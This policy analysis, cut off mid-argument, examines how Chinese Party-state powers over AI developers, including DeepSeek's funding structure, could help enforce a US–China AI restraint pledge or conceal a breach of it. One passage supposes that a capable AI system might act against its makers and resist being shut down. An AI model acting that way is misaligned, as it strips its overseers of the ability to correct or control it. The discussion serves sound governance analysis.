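# Party control over Chinese AI labs: does it make restraint pledges easier to enforce or easier to break in secret?

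## The question, the Chinese AI companies and the US–China talks

At least eight companies in China train advanced AI models, all under the supervision of the Chinese Communist Party. The Party and the government bodies it directs (together, the party-state) license AI products, hold shares in some developers and keep Party organisations inside many companies. If China promised another country to limit how far or how fast advanced AI develops on its territory (a restraint pledge), those powers would affect whether the promise was kept.

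Such a pledge could fail through company evasion or state cheating. In company evasion, a company breaks the pledge against Beijing's wishes, for instance by training a forbidden model in a data centre that no official knows about. In state cheating, Beijing orders a forbidden project, or learns of one and lets it run. The treaty partner might see the same thing in both cases, such as a large undeclared data centre, but the remedies differ. The partner should want Beijing to have more power over its companies to prevent company evasion, but that power doesn't help against state cheating and may do harm, because a government that can make a company stop a project can usually also make it keep the project secret.

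Some cases are borderline, such as a provincial government hiding a local company's data centre from Beijing. This counts as company evasion, even though officials took part, because the national government made the pledge and neither ordered the breach nor knew about it.

Chip purchases are a simple example of how the same Party control could help enforce a pledge or help break it. In 2026 the Trump administration approved sales to Chinese AI firms of the H200, a powerful but second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia. The firms wanted the chips, but Beijing held up the deal, specialists wrote after the May summit in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. One of them, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, wrote that officials "slow-walked" earlier purchases while they argued over whether the chips would deepen China's dependence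 on American technology. If Beijing can keep its most successful companies from buying hardware they want, it could presumably also keep a defiant company from assembling the hardware for a model that a pledge forbids.

If the same officials wanted to cheat, they could steer chips to one laboratory and tell the supplier, the laboratory and everyone else to say nothing. Outsiders would have little evidence of it. By November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, could report only a "paucity of orders" for the H200, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Low orders alone don't show whether companies obeyed an instruction, preferred Chinese chips or found computing power elsewhere.

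### Enforcement, verification and compute

Enforcement means a government making its own companies obey, by inspecting them, fining them, withdrawing their licences or arresting their managers. Verification means outsiders checking whether a government is keeping its promise, with methods that range from satellite pictures to on-site inspections. A country can have strong enforcement without any verification. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which has no inspection system, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The Soviet government had no trouble making Biopreparat obey, but it was ordering Biopreparat to violate the convention.

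Many proposals for inspecting compliance with an AI pledge start with compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Training adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers over and over to improve its output, and for the largest models this takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Algorithms and data also matter, but they are easy to copy and hide. Chips are physical objects that only a few companies make, and large numbers of them need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity.

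Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure their computing power in a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. A cluster of 20,000 chips that each work at half the speed of an H100 comes to 10,000 H100e. The conversion is rough because it ignores each chip's memory and how fast the chips exchange data, both of which affect training.

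The arithmetic shows why the size of a cluster matters so much. An H100 can perform about 10^15 calculations per second at the numerical precision common in training, and a real training run might achieve 40% of that. Take as an imaginary ceiling 10^25 calculations for any one model, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A cluster of 10,000 H100e would reach it in about 29 days:

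10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds.

A cluster of 100,000 H100 equivalents would need less than three days, so a partner who wants to catch a breach in progress has to know beforehand where the big clusters are.

### The companies and the bodies that govern them

These are the main Chinese developers whose behaviour a pledge would have to cover:

- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, which the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng started in 2023 with his fund's money, and which became world-famous in January 2025 with a cheap reasoning model, R1.
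- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, maker of the Qwen models, many of which anyone can download and run.
- Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, makes the Ernie models and designs AI chips of its own.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, whose chatbot Doubao is among the most popular in China.
- Tencent, owner of the messaging app WeChat and a large games business, with a model family called Hunyuan.
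- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up known for its Kimi models.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models; the United States put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025.
- MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up that makes text, speech and video models.

None of the eight is a state-owned company, though state funds have bought into some of them. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent run large data centres and rent out capacity. Most of the start-ups depend heavily on rented machines, so a regulator could put pressure on them through the companies that supply those machines. DeepSeek is an exception because it has built its own clusters.

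The Party leadership sits above the companies. It consists of Xi Jinping as general secretary, the Politburo and its Standing Committee, and the central commissions through which they set policy for whole fields. Three bodies below it handle most matters that concern AI developers. The Cyberspace Administration of China polices online content and data, and handles registration, which is the filing and approval a public AI service needs before release. It is both a Party office and a state agency, with the same staff serving as both. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees telecommunications and electronics, licenses data-centre operators and writes technical standards. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning commission, steers large investments, including where data centres go and how they get their power.

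These bodies do not always want the same thing. In DigiChina's forum, Lee described the H200 dispute as a contest between "security hawks" and "development boosters", and suggested that actual shipments would show which camp was gaining. "Beijing" is shorthand for the outcome of such contests, and can hide a good deal of disagreement.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai trace the government dialogue on AI to November 2023, when the US and Chinese presidents met in San Francisco. Officials held one round of talks, in May 2024, and later that year the two sides agreed on the importance of keeping nuclear weapons under human control. Formal contact on AI risks then lapsed for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter AI Safety in China.

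President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 ended the gap. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two leaders had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo gave no agenda, but Bessent described a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Such a protocol would commit both governments to guarding against criminals and terrorists, but it would not require either to hold back its own AI development.

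Chinese specialists also had modest hopes. The newsletter quoted Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and preferred narrow steps such as exchanges on how to test models for safety. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured exchanges on incident reports and evaluation methods, but wrote that China would not accept compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Neither scholar speaks for the government, but Cai's condition would matter in any negotiation over verification, because whoever designs the inspections also decides what counts as a breach.

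Trump and Xi met again in Washington in late September. Beforehand, Trump said he expected no moves on guardrails. Superintelligence, his preferred word for AI, would be a big topic, but he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and said China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). At the summit, both governments announced a new channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and planned an AI dialogue for November, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). After an incident, the channel helps each side find out whether the other caused it deliberately, but it does not oblige either side to report how much compute it has. Trump has also said he does not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's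 *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

The third meeting of the year took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Reuters reported his account, and AsiaOne republished it. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi urging both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI "under human control", but does not mention military decisions or an agreement on AI. The two accounts are compatible, but only the American one describes a commitment. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how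 the understanding would work in practice.

Some coverage, including BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), reported a deal on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The phrase comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC. According to Reuters' account of the interview, carried in B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), Trump said that he and Xi both think guardrails are a good thing, at least at a minimal level. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not got into definitions. Xinhua's readout contains nothing about guardrails. BigGo Finance also reported that Trump said the same day that he opposed strong regulation of superintelligence and would not allow it. The "minimum guardrails" are best read as Trump's description of an attitude he believes Xi shares.

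So no binding limit on AI development exists between the two countries. The 2024 statement and the Shenzhen understanding concern how armed forces use AI, and both governments could fully honour them while training models of any size. The outside constraint on Chinese developers is American export policy, which Washington tightened three days before the Shenzhen meeting by extending its restrictions to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, listed AI chips among the big disputes that the meeting left open. The United States imposes these controls unilaterally, and China has promised nothing in return. A pledge that replaced them would need to be handled quite differently.

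A Chinese restraint pledge is therefore possible, but current evidence suggests it is not near. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but prize AI as a way to compete, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. The question is worth asking before a pledge exists, because how much restraint Americans will accept already depends partly on whether they would trust a Chinese promise. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he also warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

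Observers disagree about how the Party's control over Chinese companies would affect such a promise. Some think it would help enforcement, because a party-state that can order a company to stop, and punish its managers if they refuse, can deliver restraint that a government with weaker powers could not. Others think it would help concealment, because the same authority lets Beijing run a forbidden project inside an obedient company and silence anyone who might expose it. A third group thinks this control is weaker than the others suppose, because companies, local governments and rival ministries bend or ignore Beijing's orders often enough that it could neither guarantee restraint nor count on keeping a large secret.

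## How the Party and the state can direct an AI company

China's rules require a company to get approval before it offers an AI model to the public, but not before it trains one. To halt a training run, an official would have to use a power that exists for some other purpose, such as a seat on the board, a licence for another product or a say over the electricity supply. How each power affects a restraint pledge depends on whether it lets officials see what a company is training, stop the training, or order a forbidden run without outsiders finding out.

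### Party committees

The Party constitution calls for a Party organisation in every workplace with at least three full Party members. The Company Law has provided for these organisations since 1993, and a 2005 amendment made them mandatory (von Carnap, *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics*, 2025). Article 18 of the current law, revised in 2023, also requires companies to provide the "necessary conditions" for Party activities, which in practice means rooms, working time and some money.

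A Party committee's powers depend on who owns the company. In a state-owned company, the Party constitution gives the committee a leading role, and under the Company Law it discusses major business decisions. The Party secretary usually also chairs the board. Such a committee could stop a large training project before the directors voted on it. In a private company, the committee's tasks are to guide and supervise the company's compliance with the law, lead the trade union and the Communist Youth League branch, and promote the company's "healthy development". It has no vote on the budget and no right to veto a project, so the committees at the eight developers, all of them private, can't order a training run to stop.

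A Party branch's work in a small company can be mundane. In July 2026 Fenzhuan Technology, an app and device company in Shenzhen, opened a Party branch with local Party officials at the ceremony. According to 中华网's *分转科技成立党支部，探索科技企业党业融合新路径* (2026), a promotional item on a Chinese news portal, the branch will hold policy talks, recruit the best engineers into the Party and organise charity work. It also gives the company a way to pass requests up to the government. None of these activities involves reviewing products, though a promotional item would probably leave out anything awkward.

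A big company's Party organisation has far more members who could notice a forbidden training run. Von Carnap lists Baidu and Alibaba among the companies with Party organisations, and reports that Alibaba had 200 cells with more than 7,000 members by 2018. That was around a tenth of its staff at the time. If members were spread randomly, a team of 50 engineers would have about five, and only one such team in 200 would have none. So there is probably a Party member near almost any large training run at Alibaba. But that member would still have to realise that the run is forbidden and be willing to report it. The report would also go first to the company's own Party committee, whose leaders are often executives. At ByteDance, for example, Zhang Fuping has served as both Party secretary and editor-in-chief. This overlap gives the Party influence over management, but managers who want to hide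 something may also control how it gets reported to the Party.

Published figures for how many private companies have a Party organisation conflict. Von Carnap cites an official count of 1.6 million cells in private companies by 2023, and says that on average more than 90% of companies have a cell, rising to close to 100% in technology. The Party's Organisation Department, which keeps the membership statistics, reported that 73.1% of private companies, or 1.877 million, had a Party organisation at the end of 2017. Neither the 90% nor the 73.1% figure can refer to all registered businesses, because China had about 27 million private companies in 2017 and about 53 million in 2023. If each of the 1.6 million cells belonged to a different company, they would cover about 3% of the 2023 total.

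Most of the gap comes from the denominators. If 1.877 million companies are 73.1% of the total, the total is about 2.6 million, so the Department evidently left out nine in ten registered companies. Presumably most of those were shells or businesses with fewer than three Party members. The figures above 90% fit the largest companies. The All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, the official business association, has found Party organisations in more than nine-tenths of the 500 biggest private ones. The count of 1.6 million doesn't show how many companies have cells, because one company can have hundreds. It also appears to match the Department's total for enterprises of every kind, including state-owned ones, so the private total must be lower. The high percentages are the relevant ones for Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent. A start-up with 200 employees may have a single branch,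 or none if few of its staff are members.

### Golden shares

Shareholders in a Chinese limited company normally vote in proportion to the capital they put in, but Company Law lets the articles of association, the company's internal rulebook, set a different arrangement. This makes possible a golden share, in which a state fund buys about 1% of a company and the articles give it rights that an ordinary 1% holder would not get. Those can include appointing a director, vetoing certain decisions or censoring content, according to von Carnap, who adds that the details are often unclear. The formal owner is usually a vehicle such as the China Internet Investment Fund, while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) typically exercises the rights.

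ByteDance and Alibaba are the best-known cases. In April 2021 a company partly owned by the internet fund took 1% of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary, now called Beijing Douyin Information Service, for just 2 million yuan (about $300,000). It also got one of the three board seats, which went to Wu Shugang, an official who had worked at the CAC. In January 2023 another vehicle of the fund took 1% of Guangzhou Antler Information Technology, an Alibaba subsidiary in digital media.

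One director out of three can read the board papers, argue and report back to the CAC, but can be outvoted two to one unless the company's articles give that director a veto. A veto covers only the decisions listed in the articles, and only in that subsidiary. Alibaba develops its Qwen models in its cloud business, so a share in a media subsidiary gives the CAC no formal say over them. Von Carnap's list of confirmed cases also includes the parent company, Alibaba Group Holding, and special rights there could extend to the cloud business, depending on what they cover.

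Companies have a reason to accept these arrangements, because a golden share can help them get the media and publishing licences they need. This fits the view of analysts, reported by von Carnap, that the shares are few and aimed mainly at content and data on the most influential internet platforms. His list of confirmed cases includes neither DeepSeek nor Baidu, despite the reach of Baidu's search engine. To enforce a restraint pledge through golden shares, Beijing would have to buy new ones in the companies that own the training clusters and write decisions about compute into the articles of association.

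### Registration of algorithms and models

Two procedures apply to AI services. The lighter one, algorithm filing, dates from March 2022 and covers services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of launching a service, the provider tells the CAC what kind of algorithm it uses and where, and submits its own risk assessment. If the papers are complete, the CAC has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the provider must display to users. Filing is closer to a notification than a licence, since the service is already running.

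Generative AI services that the public can use face a stricter procedure, under interim measures that took effect in August 2023. In practice it works like this:

1. The company tests its training data and its model. Under a technical guideline from February 2024, since turned into a national standard, staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The company also writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from undermining state power to violating privacy, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must pass.
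2. It sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC, with a description of the data, the instructions for the people who label it and a list of blocked keywords.
3. The provincial office checks the papers, puts questions of its own to the model and forwards the case to the national CAC.
4. If the national CAC agrees, the service gets a registration number and can open to the public. A product that merely uses somebody else's registered model goes through a shorter provincial procedure.

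The approval comes after a model has been trained. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and let invited users try it, but the general public had to wait until 31 August, when the first group of companies got approval. The training was long over by then. Without approval, Baidu would have lost customers and revenue, but its engineers could have gone on using the model.

Article 2 of the interim measures deliberately exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A developer could therefore train a model far above the ceiling in a restraint pledge and use it to write code or help design the next model, without ever having to register it. This gap is serious because a model that speeds up a company's own research might be what the other country worries about.

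Registration could still help with enforcement, because a company that needs the CAC's goodwill for its public products risks losing it by breaking other rules. Article 19 of the measures lets officials inspect a provider and demand an explanation of the source, size and type of its training data and of how its algorithm works. Officials could easily add a question about training compute. But an inspector would need some reason to ask about a model that the company hasn't mentioned.

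Ethics review is the closest thing to a check before training. Rules from 2023 require organisations that do research in sensitive areas to set up ethics committees, and some projects also need a second review by outside experts. These include algorithmic models that could mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at stake. The rules apply to the research itself as well as the product. But the committee belongs to the company, and the list of projects that need outside review is based on what a system will do and sets no threshold for training compute. It is therefore unclear whether a very large general-purpose model would need that review.

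Officials and state-linked bodies also visit companies. In 2026, the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation founded by the Chinese state, visited Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and several security companies to look at how they manage risks. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Mobilizes Tech Champions to Standardize State-Managed Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) presents this as a sweeping inspection and reports that the companies had controls in place from initial training to public release. "Inspection" is probably too strong a word, because the committee can't license or fine anyone. But if the article describes the controls correctly, Baidu and Alibaba already keep internal training records that a regulator could request.

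### State capital and DeepSeek's two funding rounds

A state investor might get more influence than a regulator, because it can negotiate rights in exchange for money. DeepSeek is a good test of this because it took no outside investment until 2026, then raised about 157 billion yuan in two rounds.

DeepSeek's first funding round, in June, raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion). Liang Wenfeng was the largest investor, with around 20 billion yuan of his own money, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*. There had been speculation that China's state chip fund would lead the round. The state invested directly through the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which Beijing set up in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan. The fund paid about 980 million yuan for roughly 0.28% of the company, as 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地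 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reported from the business registry. Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the other outside investors invested through a partnership called Hangzhou Chengli, which then held about 8.52%.

Press reports said that the state fund was the only outside investor with voting rights, and the registry supports this. It lists the fund as a direct shareholder, while the other outside investors own shares of Hangzhou Chengli, a limited partnership that Liang controls. In a Chinese limited partnership, the general partner makes the decisions and the limited partners supply money. Hangzhou Chengli's general partner is a small consulting company, Hangzhou Chengce, and Liang owns 99% of it. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026), a Chinese news report on the second round, also states that every investor except the state fund gave up their votes in June. However, the fund has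 only 0.28% of the votes, which isn't enough to block anything on its own.

The second round was twice as large, at about 105.5 billion yuan, and valued DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion yuan, or $92 billion, according to press reports cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). DeepSeek has not confirmed the amount. State-owned investors supplied 27% of the money, up from 2% in June, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, as summarized in Chinese by 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). The new state investors include the telecom companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the brokerages CITIC Securities and CICC, and the insurer China Life.

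Readers can check the 27% figure against the registry. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists each investor's share of the new partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan. Investors linked to China Mobile, CITIC Securities, China Life, China Telecom, CICC and the state-owned chipmaker SMIC hold a combined 26.5%. The national fund put in another billion yuan directly, which brings the total close to 27%.

After the registry change of 17 November, DeepSeek had five shareholders. The stakes below come from 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026).

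| Shareholder | Stake | Who casts the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership from before the fundraising | 49.70% | Liang |
| Liang Wenfeng, directly | 25.60% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan, investors of the second round | 17.27% | Liang, through the general partner |
| Hangzhou Chengli, outside investors of the first round | 7.04% | Liang, through the general partner |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.39% | The fund |

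The later round therefore brought in almost thirty times as much state money as the first but hardly any more state votes. At the reported valuation, 27% of 105.5 billion yuan buys about 4.6% of DeepSeek, nearly all of it without a vote. Liang's economic stake, direct and indirect, is about 67.42%, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). That alone would exceed the two-thirds majority that Company Law requires to change the articles, merge or close the company. Through the partnerships, Liang casts more than 99% of the votes. According to 郑's figures, Hangzhou Chengce controls Hangzhou Chengyan with only 0.0001% of its capital, which makes its stake much like a golden share held by the founder.

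The national fund seems to have bought an ordinary stake at the market price, although its stake also looks like a golden share in being tiny and direct. In the second round the fund paid about a billion yuan for 0.16% of the company, which implies a valuation of about 618 billion yuan, practically the same as for every other investor. ByteDance's golden share, by contrast, cost 2 million yuan. A private shareholder agreement could still give the fund a veto or a right to information that the registry doesn't show.

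Other details of the deal suggest that DeepSeek had more bargaining power than its investors. It vetted them and rejected at least one whom several fund managers wanted to bring in, 杨 reports. Some investors asked for better terms and were told there was no room to negotiate. They also got little information about the company. One state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through this kind of structure. In June, the investors without votes had agreed to keep their money in for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner, so they couldn't easily threaten to leave.

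State capital therefore gives Beijing almost no formal power to stop a training run at DeepSeek, and little ability to monitor one. It may give Beijing some influence, because China Mobile and CITIC Securities answer to the Party and DeepSeek may later want more money, customers or data-centre capacity from such companies. A stock-market listing would make a bigger difference. DeepSeek reportedly plans to file a prospectus by the end of 2026 and list on Shanghai's STAR Market in 2027 (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*). To list, it would need the securities regulator's approval and would have to publish audited accounts, in which a very large purchase of computing equipment would be hard to miss.

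DeepSeek is also unusual, because few founders have 20 billion yuan to invest in their own company. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) cites figures from the data provider Zerone showing that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. A start-up that needs money therefore has few other sources. Z.ai, for instance, took money from funds owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu in 2025. But city funds usually want jobs and tax revenue, and a city that has invested in a local AI company may be reluctant to see Beijing shut down the company's largest project.

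Listed companies such as Baidu and Alibaba are harder to influence with money because they can raise it from investors around the world. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, has also long held most of the company's votes through a special class of shares.

### Summonses, travel limits, chips and power

Much of the pressure on Chinese technology companies involves neither shares nor licences. Regulators can summon executives to a formal interview, tell them what is wrong and set a deadline for fixing it. The interview carries no penalty, but executives know that fines or a suspension may follow. Officials held 1,998 of these interviews in the first 500 days after the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, or about four a day, according to von Carnap. In 2024 they held 11,159, or about 30 a day. The practice has become routine, though few of these interviews can have concerned advanced AI.

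Officials also hold confidential "tea chats" to remind executives of the limits without leaving a public record. This informal pressure could stop a training run faster than any of the formal powers, because an executive who refuses puts the whole company at risk, and many know what happened to others. In 2018, for example, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, published a letter of self-criticism after regulators objected to content on its apps. However, officials have to know about a run before they can pressure anyone to stop it. They could also use private pressure just as effectively to get a laboratory to carry out a forbidden project, with secrecy laws discouraging staff from talking.

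Beijing can also limit where people travel. China's exit and entry law lets government departments stop citizens from going abroad if they judge that the trip might harm national security or interests. Softer methods are more common. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and other reports at the time described DeepSeek's owner collecting some researchers' passports. Travel limits keep knowledge in China, along with the people who could tell a foreign government about a breach, but they don't stop a lab from training a model.

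Officials can also control a company through its access to chips, electricity and sites. Beijing can hold back official imports, as it did with the H200, but it has less control over the grey market. American rules bar the sale of Nvidia's newer B300 chips to China. According to 智东西, the price of a server with eight of them still rose there from about 15 million to 19 million yuan during DeepSeek's second round, more than five times the price in most countries. These prices show that the chips are being sold in China, so officials either tolerate the trade or can't stop it. A company that breaks a pledge against Beijing's wishes might buy its hardware on the same market.

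Electricity is harder to smuggle. China's energy rules generally require an official review of new projects that will use more than 5 million kilowatt-hours a year. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips, with its servers and cooling, draws roughly 13 megawatts. Running all year, it would use

13,000 kW × 8,760 hours ≈ 114 million kilowatt-hours,

or more than twenty times the threshold. Planning officials should therefore know about any new site big enough for a serious breach, and the grid company could switch it off. But the review covers a building and its energy use, not the programs that run inside. A data centre with permission to serve video-streaming customers might be training a forbidden model, and the electricity meter alone wouldn't settle the question.

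Officials who want something from a company's AI laboratory can also make it easier or harder for the company's other businesses to get permits and contracts. Baidu needs permits from city governments to run its robotaxis, and both Baidu and Alibaba sell cloud services to public bodies and state-owned companies. DeepSeek is less exposed because it has fewer businesses to threaten and owns its clusters, though it still needs chips and power.

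The table sets each instrument against the three powers. Its entries for stopping a run assume that officials already know about it.

| Instrument | Who uses it | See a training run | Stop it | Direct one secretly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party committee in a state-owned company | The company's Party secretary and the Party body above | Yes | Yes, before the board votes | Yes, through internal Party instructions |
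| Party committee in a private company | Party members on staff and the local Party body | Partly, if members report | No, only influence managers | Can pass on a message, but managers must act on it |
| Golden share | Usually the CAC, through a state fund | Only what reaches that subsidiary's board | Only with a veto that covers it | Little |
| Registration | The CAC | Mostly models meant for the public | No, only block their release | No |
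| State capital at DeepSeek | The national AI fund and state-owned investors | Little | No | Little |
| Summonses and private warnings | The CAC and other regulators | Only if they know what to ask | Usually, through fear of penalties | Yes |
| Travel limits | Government departments and employers | No | No | Helps keep a project secret |
| Chips, power and sites | Planning and industry ministries, cities, grid companies | The site, but not the program | Yes, by cutting off supply | Yes, by steering supply to a chosen laboratory |
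| Other permits and state contracts | Cities, ministries, state-owned customers | No | Only influence | Can reward a company that cooperates |

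## The case that Party control makes restraint enforceable

People who think Party control would strengthen a restraint pledge argue that Beijing could stop its AI companies if it chose to. They also argue that it has a selfish reason to do so, because a ruling party can't risk losing control of an AI system or a company. If both claims are right, Beijing would be enforcing a limit it wanted anyway, and its treaty partner would have little to fear from Chinese companies.

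### An order to a handful of companies

An order to stop training would go to very few companies. The eight main developers, Huawei and the three state-owned telecom operators probably run or rent most of China's large training clusters, so officials could call them all in at once. By contrast, to reduce smog in the 2010s, Beijing had to change the behaviour of many thousands of factories, often against the wishes of local officials.

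The number of organizations that officials must watch may not stay small. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, a training run that takes 10,000 H100e today would take 1,250 in three years. Far more companies and universities could afford a run of that size.

A company that wanted to fight the order would get little help from the courts. Chinese companies can sue government agencies and sometimes win, but under the Administrative Litigation Law the agency can normally keep enforcing its order during the case. The law also bars courts from hearing cases about acts of state in fields such as defence and foreign affairs, and the government could argue that an order carrying out a treaty is an act of state. Judges also answer to the Party. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, told judges to resist judicial independence,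 which he called an erroneous Western idea.

Few executives would sue over the order, since the same officials can threaten their other licences and contracts. Party members on the staff could also report colleagues who ignored it, although the Party committee in a private company can't veto a project.

Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research company Omdia, argued in September that Beijing's authority over infrastructure and business may leave it better placed than Washington to respond to an AI disaster, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, cautioned that neither government seems ready for a real loss of control. Responding to a disaster would be easier than enforcing a pledge in one respect, because everyone would know that something had gone wrong. To enforce a pledge, officials have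 to look for training runs that nobody has complained about.

### Party committees and nuclear inspectors

Most treaty proposals assume institutions that China doesn't have. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would ban the development of superintelligence for 20 years. It relies on national regulators that license large training runs, can shut projects down and don't take orders from politicians. No Chinese regulator fits that description, and the obvious candidate, the CAC, is a Party office.

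One suggestion is to adapt the plan by dropping the requirement for independence and instead requiring technical competence and results that outsiders can check. Party committees could then apply the safety rules inside the companies. The Party leadership might adopt the compute ceiling as an internal instruction, require each committee to report how its company uses its clusters, and hold the Party secretary personally responsible for false reports. Today's committees would need engineers who understand training runs, and secretaries who aren't also the managers they are supposed to check. The committees would care about safety only as much as the Party leadership did.

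Civil nuclear power is the best precedent for this kind of arrangement. The National Nuclear Safety Administration licenses China's reactors, and the China Atomic Energy Authority deals with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Both are part of ministries that the Party runs. Yet IAEA inspectors, working alongside Chinese officials, check some of China's civil facilities under an agreement that took effect in 1989.

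The nuclear industry also shows that Beijing can pause a strategic technology. Five days after the Fukushima accident began in March 2011, China's cabinet, the State Council, stopped approving new nuclear plants and ordered safety checks on all existing ones. At the time, China was building more reactors than any other country. Approvals resumed 19 months later, under stricter standards. No treaty required the pause, and the companies had no realistic way to resist it.

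But the state owned those companies, and it owns none of the eight AI developers. Work also continued on reactors already under construction, so the pause was more like a ban on new data centres than an order to shut down existing ones.

The inspections are a weaker precedent than the pause. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state, so Beijing decides which civil facilities to offer for inspection, and its military sites stay closed. IAEA inspectors can confirm that nuclear material at a listed plant is where it should be, but they can't rule out unlisted plants. Beijing can also withdraw voluntary cooperation. It stopped sending the IAEA annual figures for its civil plutonium after reporting those for 2016. A similar arrangement for AI would get foreign inspectors into data centres Beijing had declared, which would help against evasion by companies but do much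 less against cheating by the state.

### Why the Party might want to stop

The claim about motive starts from regime security, meaning the survival of Communist Party rule. The argument goes like this:

1. The Party puts its hold on power above its other goals, including economic growth.
2. A sufficiently capable AI system might act against its makers' wishes and resist attempts to shut it down. Even if it stayed obedient, it might make the company that owned it more powerful than the state.
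3. Either outcome would threaten Party rule.
4. So the Party will prevent such a system at home, whatever other countries do.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has made a bold version of this argument. He thinks China and the United States would each hold back from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, even without a treaty. Each would do so out of self-interest, because neither government gains from letting one of its companies build something that takes power away from it. Once both had stopped uncontrollable AGI at home, they would share an interest in stopping it everywhere else. He thinks this hasn't happened yet because wishful thinking and well-funded disinformation have convinced leaders that someone will work out how to control AGI in time.

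Elon Musk said in 2023 that he had made a similar point to senior officials in Beijing, warning them that a superintelligence could end up running China instead of the Party.

The argument about companies is weaker than the one about machines. The crackdown on Alibaba and other technology companies in 2020–21 suggests that the Party won't tolerate a private rival. But if Beijing fears that a company might become too powerful, it can take over the project and continue it. Under a restraint pledge, the state would then be cheating, where before a company was evading the rules. The Party has a reason to end the project altogether only if it fears that nobody could control the system.

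How strong that fear has to be depends on what the other country does. Suppose China's leaders think there is a probability p that a planned system escapes their control. They expect a gain G if it stays under control and a loss L if it doesn't. The expected value of building it is then

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

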